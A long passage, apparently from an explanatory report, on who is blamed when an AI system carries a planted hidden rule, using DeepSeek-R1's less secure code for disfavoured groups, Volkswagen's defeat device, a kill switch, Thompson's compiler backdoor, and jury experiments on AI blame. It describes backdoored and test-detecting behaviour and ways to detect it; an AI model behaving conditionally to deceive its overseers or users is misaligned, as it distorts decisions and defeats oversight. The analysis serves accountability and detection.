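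Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is an increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%", but it amounts to only about 20 more flawed answers out of 250. With 121 descriptions to choose from, a single gap of that size could be luck. The researchers also found significantly less secure code when they mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, which is stronger evidence than the Tibet result alone.

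Another AI model graded the answers for security. A person checked a sample of 85, and CrowdStrike reported that the grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Grading mistakes could distort the exact percentages, but they would create a false pattern only if the model graded code for these groups differently.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a brief refusal as its answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, and concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

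CrowdStrike stresses that it does not have enough information to determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The researchers think DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. They suggest emergent misalignment instead, in which training that associated these groups with something bad might have made the model's work for them worse in general. If so, somebody deliberately shaped how the model treated the groups, but the faulty code was accidental.

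That explanation fits Betley's experiments, but CrowdStrike did not test it. Researchers could test it by giving a comparable model similar political training, without any insecure code, and checking whether it wrote worse code for the same customers. If it did, that would show the behaviour could arise by accident, but DeepSeek could still have produced it on purpose.

Some coverage was much less cautious about intent than the researchers who made the finding. They thought a deliberate attempt to produce insecure code was unlikely, but VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests to check the figures. To establish intent, they would also need DeepSeek's training data and the instructions its staff worked from. Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training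 data and algorithms to the authorities, so a regulator may be able to see some of that evidence, while a foreign company that uses the model to write its software cannot.

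## How blame was settled when programmers hid conditions in ordinary software

Investigators have more experience with hidden conditions in ordinary software, where a programmer has to write the condition into the code and anyone who finds it can read it. Even so, blame can take a long time to settle. German courts are still trying people over the best-known case, Volkswagen's diesel engines, more than eleven years after it came to light.

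### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* it signed with the US Department of Justice in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors in engine development had employees write software to cheat the official emissions test. The supervisors were designing a diesel engine for the American market in about 2006, and had realised that they could not build one that both met stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough buyers.

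In that test the car stands on rollers and runs through a published pattern of speeds. When the engine software detected this pattern, the car cleaned its exhaust well enough to pass. Otherwise the software cut back the cleaning, and emissions of nitrogen oxides were sometimes 35 times the American standard. Under American law, such a function is a defeat device.

In 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen also installed the new version in cars it had already sold, telling customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

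Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cheating without reading any code, by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A few drives were enough because the cars polluted nearly all the time and ran cleanly only under test conditions. The ministry's assistant misbehaves only on a few tenders, so someone who watched it for a week would probably notice nothing.

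The measurements did not prove intent either. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and the company offered repairs without mentioning the real cause. Regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran more tests and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that the company at first denied using a defeat device. It admitted using one in September.

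### From the software to its authors

The facts that Volkswagen accepted show that supervisors were involved, which rules out the easiest explanation for a company to give, that a few engineers acted on their own. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a similar function from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, existed purely to beat the test and could not go into the American project as it stood. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to a head of engine development, who decided in November to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The next head approved the project again after a contentious meeting on 5 October 2007. In 2012, when engineers explained the suspected cause of the failing parts to two other supervisors, each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it.

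The plea agreement identifies these supervisors only by letters. In its announcement of charges against individuals, quoted in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the Justice Department said that a manager named Hadler had presided over what appears to be the same contentious meeting. The engineer James Liang pleaded guilty and admitted that he and others had planned the cheating software, according to a copy of his plea agreement published by Derechos Human Rights.

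Employees also tried to destroy the evidence. Shortly before Volkswagen ordered its staff to preserve documents, one of its lawyers advised engineers to check what they had, and several took this as advice to delete it. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. The destruction led to one of Volkswagen's three felony convictions in the case, for obstruction of justice, according to the US Department of Justice.

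Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion over about 585,000 cars. It accepted responsibility under American law because its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors could therefore convict the company before anyone had settled how to divide the blame among its staff.

Dividing the blame has taken much longer. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig found four former Volkswagen managers guilty of fraud, as Connor reports in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025). RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal* (2025) names Jens Hadler, a former head of diesel engine development, as the manager who got the longest sentence, four and a half years in prison.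 The former head of drive electronics got two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the most senior of the four, got a suspended sentence of one year and three months, according to The Car Guide's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025).

Those verdicts are not final. The four regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports. Martin Winterkorn, who ran the company until September 2015, denies criminal responsibility, and the court has suspended his case because of his health. Another trial began in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, with six defendants and hearings scheduled until December 2028. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars.

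A separate German case against three men from Audi did become final, in December 2025. wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* summarises the judgment. Wolfgang Hatz, a former head of engine development, and an engineer had arranged for the devices to go into the cars from 2008. Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, had not ordered the manipulation, but he stopped the sales far too late. All three had confessed. They received suspended sentences and had to pay money.

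The court could therefore blame a manager who had not helped plant the condition. By the same reasoning, a manager at the ministry's AI supplier who learned of the engineer's rule and left the assistant in service could share the blame for every contract it distorted afterwards. This comparison leaves aside today's liability rules for AI.

### The developer whose code checked his own account

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, used a hidden condition against his employer. A reorganisation in 2018 had reduced his responsibilities and system access. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers by endlessly starting new tasks, and had deleted colleagues' profile files. He had also written a "kill switch", which the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025) describes.

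The kill switch was written to lock everyone out if Lu's account was no longer enabled in Active Directory, the company's register of user accounts. On 9 September 2019 the company put him on leave and asked him to hand in his laptop. The code activated and affected thousands of users around the world.

A lockout after a developer leaves can have an innocent cause, such as a login service that runs under the developer's account and fails when an administrator closes the account. Lu's code made this explanation unlikely, because he had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". He called other code "Hakai", Japanese for destruction, and "HunShui", which prosecutors translated from Chinese as sleep or lethargy, as The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) reports.

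Other evidence came from outside the code. Lu had searched the internet for ways to gain higher access rights, hide running processes and delete files quickly. On the day he had to return his work laptop, he deleted encrypted data from it. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The damage cost his employer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

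Lu's condition depended on his own employment, which made him a suspect even before anyone looked at his searches. The ministry's engineer chose a feature of certain tenders as the condition, which casts suspicion on the supplier who wins them, if on anyone.

### When the source code is clean

Anyone who relies on source code as evidence assumes that it matches the program the computer runs. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into a separate file that the machine can execute. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could produce a program that doesn't match its source code in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his lecture accepting the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing.

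Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have spotted this. But a new version of a compiler is usually translated by an older one, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new version. Once he had compiled the altered source, he could delete both alterations from it, because each compiler would insert them into the next. A reader would then have found nothing wrong in the source of either the compiler or the login program.

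Thompson explained the inheritance with a harmless example. A programmer tells the compiler once which number stands for a certain character, then removes the number from the source. Later versions still translate the character correctly because each gets the number from the version before it. He said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. The inheritance in the coup argument is similar, except that a compiler copies its hidden addition exactly.

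Thompson also observed that a compiler's mistranslation is a Trojan horse if deliberate and a bug if accidental. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson had tried the attack on another group, whose members never noticed it even when they examined the translated programs, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool they used to examine them.

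*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to check a compiler for hidden additions like Thompson's, which Wheeler set out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. In the simplest case, someone has used the suspect compiler to translate its own source. An investigator translates that source with a second, independently built compiler. The resulting file differs from the suspect one because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do what the source prescribes. The investigator then uses this new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler also does only what its source prescribes, the final file should match it bit for bit, but additions like Thompson's would show up as a difference.

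Wheeler demonstrated this on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt the second compiler, which the investigator can choose after the attack. A match shows that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, but they still have to read it to know whether the compiler is harmless.

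### What carries over to a trained model

Training also turns readable data into weights that people cannot read. An investigator could therefore try a version of Wheeler's check on the ministry's assistant by repeating the fine-tuning from the company's files and comparing the weights. If the engineer had edited the weights directly, or handed over a cleaned-up version of the training file, the two sets of weights should differ.

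The two sets of weights might also differ even if everyone was honest. Wheeler's method requires a compiler that always turns the same source into the same file. Training usually involves random choices, and processors that add numbers in a different order can round them differently, so two runs on the same examples may end with different weights. To repeat a run exactly, the company would need a record of those random choices and much the same software and machines. Training on a different system would make the check more independent, but would almost certainly produce different weights. A second round of training would not make them match.

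An exact match would show that the weights came from those examples, but it would not let anyone read the rule, as an investigator could with a compiled program's source code. A training file contains only tenders and rankings, so nobody has to write down anything as incriminating as a check of the steering wheel.

Auditors may still work out the rule from the assistant's answers, but they won't have the names and comments that programmers leave in code. The name "IsDLEnabledinAD" showed what its author intended. Without that kind of evidence, the engineer can still offer an innocent explanation for the rule.

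Dates are easier to use as evidence with AI models, because a company that keeps its old versions can compare them to find the training run that introduced the preference. But a training run can combine examples from dozens of people, some prepared months earlier, while a change to source code may be a few lines by one programmer. Investigators would need the history of the training file as well as the date of the run.

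A model's weights contain no record of who caused them to change, so investigators have to identify that person from login records and file history. Even reliable records show only who submitted a training example, not whether that person knew what it would do.

Evidence about people, such as Lu's searches or the 2006 email that warned Volkswagen's engineers, would be just as damaging if they had sabotaged a model. But Volkswagen's device produced so many emails and witnesses because people had to design, approve and repair it, and defend it to regulators, over nine years. The ministry's engineer needed nobody's approval and had no colleagues to persuade, so investigators would have to look for evidence more like Lu's searches, such as drafts of the examples, private tests of the assistant or messages to the supplier. A careful engineer may have left none of these on the company's computers.

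## How people divide blame between an AI and those behind it

Until investigators find that kind of evidence, people judging the ministry's failure don't know that the engineer exists. They know about an assistant that put a bad bid first, a company that trained it and an officer who signed. Several experiments have asked ordinary people to divide blame in similar situations. In the stories described below, nobody had secretly planted the AI's behaviour, so the results apply more to the early days of the scandal than to the period after the engineer is exposed.

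### The steps behind a judgment of blame

According to the Path Model of Blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, people judge blame by first asking whether a party helped to cause the harm, and then whether it meant to. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on the party's reasons. Otherwise, blame depends on whether the party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have.

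Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned these questions into a ranking. A party that contributed nothing to the harm gets rank 0. A party that contributed unintentionally gets rank 1 if it had neither the duty nor the ability to prevent the harm, rank 2 if it had one of them, and rank 3 if it had both. A party that contributed intentionally gets rank 4.

The ranking was tested on people acting as jurors, who answered the questions about each party and divided the fault in percentages. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally but had different ranks, the higher-ranked one got at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with about 58% if the percentages were shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party got. Two parties with identical answers got shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27%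 by chance.

In the ministry case, the ranking puts the officer at rank 3 in the first week, because the officer's signature helped cause the loss, checking bids was part of the job, and the winning bid was visibly the most expensive and failed the specification. The company also contributed, and most people would probably say that it had a duty to supply a sound product. But the word "malfunction" suggests that the company could not reasonably have prevented the failure, and anyone who accepts that would put it at rank 2. The engineer gets no blame, because nobody has heard of the engineer.

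### Taking the AI off the list

The ranking covers only people and companies. To find out what happens to blame that people first put on the AI itself, Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors two stories each, out of four. In every story someone lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several programs, one of them an AI system, and shared the recordings on a forum. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom.
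- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan without seeing a doctor, as the plan had advised, and also took a friend's suggestion to fast. The fasting damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An author's friend uploaded his unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback on it. The company trained the system on the file, and strangers got it to reproduce long passages.
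- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. To free up space, it deleted records that belonged to another business on the same server.

In each story, a single company both developed and deployed the AI, and Nguyen and colleagues call it the deployer. Its closest counterpart in the ministry's case is the company that trained the assistant. The officer corresponds to the user, and the ministry and the losing bidder correspond to the victim.

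The jurors first learned that a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three, with their earlier answers in view. Finally, the jurors learned how the law turns these percentages into money, which rarely moved anyone across a legal threshold.

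Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Each record is one juror's judgment of one story, and jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable records. They did so in 40% of the records on the leaked manuscript and 37% of those on the data loss, but in only 16% of those on the kidnapping and 10% of those on the diet plan, two stories in which the deployer had contributed nothing to the harm.

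The jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about how independent it was. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the records without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% and pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The first juror's reasoning would help a company that wants to describe the failure as a malfunction.

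The experiment provided little evidence that people blame an AI because they think it has a mind. Jurors who attributed more planning and self-control, or more capacity for pain and pleasure, to the AI systems they used every day assigned hardly any more fault to the AI. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero.

#### Measuring where the fault went

Nguyen and colleagues use two measures of "blame leakage", which occurs when fault that a juror first assigned to the AI moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

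Let *a* be the AI's share in the first round, and let Δ be the change in another party's share between the two rounds, with V for the victim, U for the user and D for the deployer. Absolute leakage is

L(abs) = Δ(V) + Δ(U) = a − Δ(D).

It is zero when the deployer takes over exactly the share the AI had. This measure also counts jurors who simply scaled up all three remaining shares so that they added up to 100 again. The stricter measure allows for that. If a party's first share was *s*, scaling up would give it 100*s*/(100 − *a*). Let E be the amount by which its actual second share exceeds this figure. Proportional leakage is

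L(prop) = E(V) + E(U) = −E(D).

Three jurors each began by assigning 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second-round answers show how the measures differ.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | about −8 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | about 0 |
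| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | about 17 |

P099 scaled up everyone's share of the fault. P167 gave all of the AI's fault to the deployer, which is more than the deployer would have received from scaling up, so the proportional figure is negative.

With the AI absent, P033 raised the victim's share of fault by 15 points and the user's by 10, an absolute leakage of 25. Scaling up the remaining shares proportionally would have given the victim 11.8, the deployer 47.1 and the user 41.2. The victim's actual share was 13.2 points above that figure and the user's was 3.8 points above, so the proportional leakage is 17. Only 15 of the 25 points had been assigned to the AI. The other 10 came from the deployer, which received less fault without the AI than with it.

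Ignoring very small shifts, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 (73%) of the 97 records that had blamed the AI. The fault went to the user in 31 of these, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 (27%) of 95 records, leaving out two because the AI had all the fault and there were no other shares to scale up.

#### How much weight the 73% can bear

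The larger figure depends on the assumption that the company behind an AI should take over all of its fault. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for that view but do not commit to it. The assumption is least convincing for the kidnapping and diet plan stories, because a juror who believed the deployer had done nothing had good reason to move the AI's fault elsewhere. The published percentages imply that those two stories account for 25 of the 97 records. Even if fault leaked in all 25, it must have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72, so those stories alone cannot explain the result.

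Both figures also exclude the jurors who never blamed the AI. Of all 389 records, about 18% showed absolute leakage and about 7% showed proportional leakage.

The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering their first answers. The form also gave the AI its own box, which might have encouraged people to assign it some of the fault. The mock jurors all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another.

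Nguyen and colleagues compare leakage to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a failure takes too much responsibility. If the public first blames the ministry's assistant and then accepts that software can't be held responsible, some of that blame may go to the officer who signed.

### Developers who were still blamed

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) seems to point the other way. It describes five experiments with British and American participants, all about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation between an AI system and a user. The AI did the hacking in four of the experiments, and the user did it in the other. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame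 it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

When Brown had told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts, participants gave him 87 points of blame on average and the AI 47. When he had only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack, he got 50 and the AI 74. The ratings hardly changed in a third version, where the AI also set its own goal after Brown mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign. Who decided to hack seems to have mattered more to participants than any further independence the AI had.

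Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it. Participants gave Brown 87 points of blame and the AI 57. So when a human and an AI were both trying to get the stolen money, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the AI had only told Brown to make money and the hacking was his idea, he got 94 points and the AI 26.

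The developer appears in the fourth experiment. In one version Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had not tested it well enough. The average blame ratings were:

| Party | Brown ordered the hacking | The AI chose the hacking |
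|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

When the AI made the decision, participants blamed the user less, but blamed the developer about as much as before. The causal ratings followed the same pattern, with the developer rated 78 in the first version and 82 in the second. The AI's causal rating in the second version was 73, which is not reliably lower than the developer's, but participants clearly blamed the developer more than the AI. Even when the story included a criminal user, they thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect developers to know more about their own systems.

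The developer's presence also seems to have reduced the blame placed on the user, Brown. When the AI chose to hack, his blame rating was 36, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment that left the developer out, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. Brown's lower rating is surprising because the new story also had him go shopping and leave the AI unattended, which should have counted against him. However, the two groups were recruited separately, and the difference between them is only just statistically significant.

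Descriptions of the machine can have a similar effect. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell to 28 when he had made only the vague request. The ministry's officer might therefore be blamed less if the company explained the failure in terms of several technical components. The experiment did not include the developer, so it does not show whether a company could reduce its own blame this way.

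### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Nguyen and colleagues had their jurors divide a fixed total, so one party could get more only if another got less. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants could give both the AI and its developer high ratings, and they did. That study also had no condition without the AI.

In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the three blame ratings add up to about 187. Converted roughly into shares of that total, the developer would have 44% of the blame, the AI 37% and the user 19%. If a court excluded the AI, someone would have to decide what to do with its 37%. Carro and Lagnado's results don't show whether participants would have reassigned it to the developer.

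The companies also behaved differently in the two studies. Investigators found that both of Carro and Lagnado's developers had done something wrong, by ignoring test results or testing too little. In Nguyen and colleagues' stories, the deployer had no part in two of the harms, and in the data loss it had no duty to check who owned the files. People may well hold a developer responsible for its own negligence without also blaming it for the machine's fault. One juror did think the developer should take on the machine's blame, and explained after the AI had been removed from the list, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The leakage figures show that many others did not fully apply that principle.

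In the first week, the ministry's case is closer to Nguyen and colleagues' stories, since nobody outside the company knows of anything the company did wrong. If someone finds out that the company let an engineer's training examples through without review, the case becomes more like one from Carro and Lagnado.

### What people know about the reason

A hidden condition conceals the real reason for a decision, and earlier experiments suggest that this affects who gets the blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) gave 209 Americans a story about a technology firm whose AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In one group's version, the AI gave no explanation. In the other two groups' versions, its stated reason was either that Taylor lacked experience or that she was a woman.

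The explanation about experience did not change how much any party was blamed, compared with no explanation. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the firm that used the system, but not for the AI, even though the AI had made the decision.

Lima and colleagues repeated the experiment with 406 people, using stories about a hospital where an AI system judged a woman with heart attack symptoms to be a non-critical case. Openly sexist reasoning again increased blame on the developer more than on the AI or the hospital. In half of the stories the patient died, and her death raised blame on all three, most of all on the hospital.

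The assistant's written justification for the overpriced bid presumably mentioned ordinary factors such as delivery times or experience. If people react as they did to Taylor's rejection, that sort of explanation won't lead them to blame the company much. The engineer's rule is more like the sexist explanation. Once auditors publish it, people will probably ask who made the assistant work that way. The comparison is imperfect because Lima and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI had come to reject women, so its developer might only have been careless.

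Participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their judgment of the AI tended to blame the AI less. Thinking about the people behind a machine may reduce how much people blame it, but it is equally possible that people who see no point in blaming machines are more inclined to mention the people behind them. Across three experiments with 1,153 participants in total, blame on the AI depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

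*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared an AI with a person and a company that did the same thing. The 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and the weather was either dry, so that many people became seriously ill, or wet enough to dilute the fertiliser.

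Blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and participants were about as willing to attribute that knowledge to the robot as to the employee or the firm. But when people became ill, the robot got less blame than the other two. A robot that knew about the pollution also got less blame when people became ill than when it did the same thing and was lucky with the rain. For people and companies, a worse outcome usually means the same blame or more.

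Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They did not test this, since the story mentioned no developer or programmer for participants to blame instead. The difference between the two robots was also only just statistically significant. If the explanation is right, blaming its AI will help a company least when the damage is worst. People might not look very hard for a responsible human when the harm is an overpriced contract that injures nobody.

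### What would change if people learned that someone had planted it

The Path Model predicts a large change in blame. The engineer goes straight to rank 4, above everyone who was merely careless, because he or she acted on purpose. The company rises to rank 3 if a proper review would have caught the doctored examples. The officer stays at rank 3 because the bid was visibly bad, whoever had rigged the ranking. The supplier joins the engineer at rank 4 if it paid for the rule, but has no rank if it knew nothing about it. Nguyen and colleagues' stories contained only unintended harm, so their results do not test the prediction about rank 4.

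Carro and Lagnado found that Brown got almost twice as much blame as the AI he ordered to do the hacking, even though the AI did all the work and was closer to the harm. Like Brown, the engineer decided exactly what the assistant should do and relied on it to carry that out. So it seems likely that most people would blame the engineer much more than the assistant once they knew the facts.

The evidence is weaker for a broad secret loyalty, where the planter chooses only a beneficiary and leaves the method to the model. In the Brown stories, Brown had a criminal aim when he chose the method and made an innocent request when the AI chose it, so the effect of his aim cannot be separated from the effect of who chose the method. None of the five experiments includes a person with a corrupt aim who leaves the method to the AI, such as a planter who wants a supplier to win by any means. The role-swapped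 story comes closest. In it, a human and an AI both took part in the crime and people blamed the human more, but he had done the hacking himself.

Exposing the engineer would not necessarily clear the company. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, the developer got 78 points of blame when the user was a criminal and 82 when he was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants apparently did not think the user's bad intentions excused the developer's negligence. However, the user, Brown, was an outsider, while the engineer worked for the company. Some people would blame the company more for that, and others might see it as another victim of the engineer.

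The officer would probably be blamed less after the discovery, as Brown was when the story included a negligent developer. It is harder to say how much less, because Carro and Lagnado's participants learned all the facts before they judged anyone. The public would first read that an AI had malfunctioned and might not hear about the engineer for months. Only Nguyen and colleagues had people revise an earlier judgment, and the new information was a legal rule rather than someone new to blame.

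An experiment could test this by telling one group about the engineer from the start and another only after its members had divided the blame. If the second group still blamed the officer more than the first did after learning about the engineer, the company's early talk of a malfunction would have done lasting damage to the officer, whom the engineer had also deceived.

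## Whether an AI can deserve the blame

The experiments show whom people blame, but people can be wrong about who deserves it. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, cites a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Computers now make many high-stakes decisions. If a computer cannot be held accountable, and the people behind it could not have prevented a particular failure, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and a company that announces a malfunction would benefit if one existed.

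### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with products that do not learn. Users know what to expect from these products because of their instructions, written or understood, and so have control over them. A user who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

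Matthias is concerned with the people and leaves open whether the lift itself could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers the machine as well. In his example, an autonomous weapon knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
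2. For some of the things a learning machine does, its makers and operators had neither.
3. So no human is responsible for the harm those things cause.
4. A machine is responsible only if people can punish it, and treatment that causes no suffering is not punishment.
5. No machine that exists or is in prospect can suffer in the required sense.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow sets a demanding standard for machine suffering, which a robot with unoiled gears does not meet. For a machine to meet it, people would have to feel sympathy for the machine and believe they owed it compensation if they had punished it by mistake.

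Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be able to answer for every death in a just war. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

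The ministry's assistant fits the second premise less well than the lift does. The lift keeps learning in the building, whereas the assistant's weights stay the same between updates, so the company can test the exact model it will deliver. But it cannot test the model on every possible tender or tell from the weights what the model has learned, and Matthias counts that as a loss of control too.

Both philosophers also accept that the makers can sometimes be blamed. Sparrow excuses programmers only if they were not negligent, and Matthias notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings.

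### Several gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that responsibility takes several forms and that AI can create a gap in each of them. All four could appear in the ministry's case:

| Gap | What is missing | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The company claims that nobody could have foreseen the ranking |
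| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The officer cannot tell a colleague why the bid came first |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to the public | The minister depends on a private company to explain the award to parliament |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | The company's managers consider only how much time the assistant saves |

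Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. The other gaps can remain after the culpability gap is closed. Even if the engineer confessed, the ministry might still be unable to explain the rest of the year's awards. The gaps can also have causes other than learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

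They also warn against expecting a technical fix to be enough. The assistant in the ministry's case already writes a justification for every ranking, and that did not help. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system, including the people in it, to align with the reasons and abilities of the relevant people. With planted behaviour, the word "relevant" matters, because the assistant did follow a person's reasons on the rigged tenders, but that person was the engineer.

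Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that they have to be a problem. Champagne answers that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This answer seems too quick, since it depends on what the words mean. Königs can reply that he is only asking whether society would be worse off.

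Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, give a stronger reason not to worry about gaps. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible and minimised the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The comparison would not cover the ministry's loss in any case, because the risk people accept when they build bridges does not include an engineer secretly weakening one.

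### Answering for a risk

One could also reject the argument's first premise. People who deploy an unpredictable machine choose to create a risk, so perhaps they should answer for the result even if they could not foresee it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A minister could do the same for a purchasing assistant. Somebody would then be answerable, but the minister would not be guilty of what the engineer had done.

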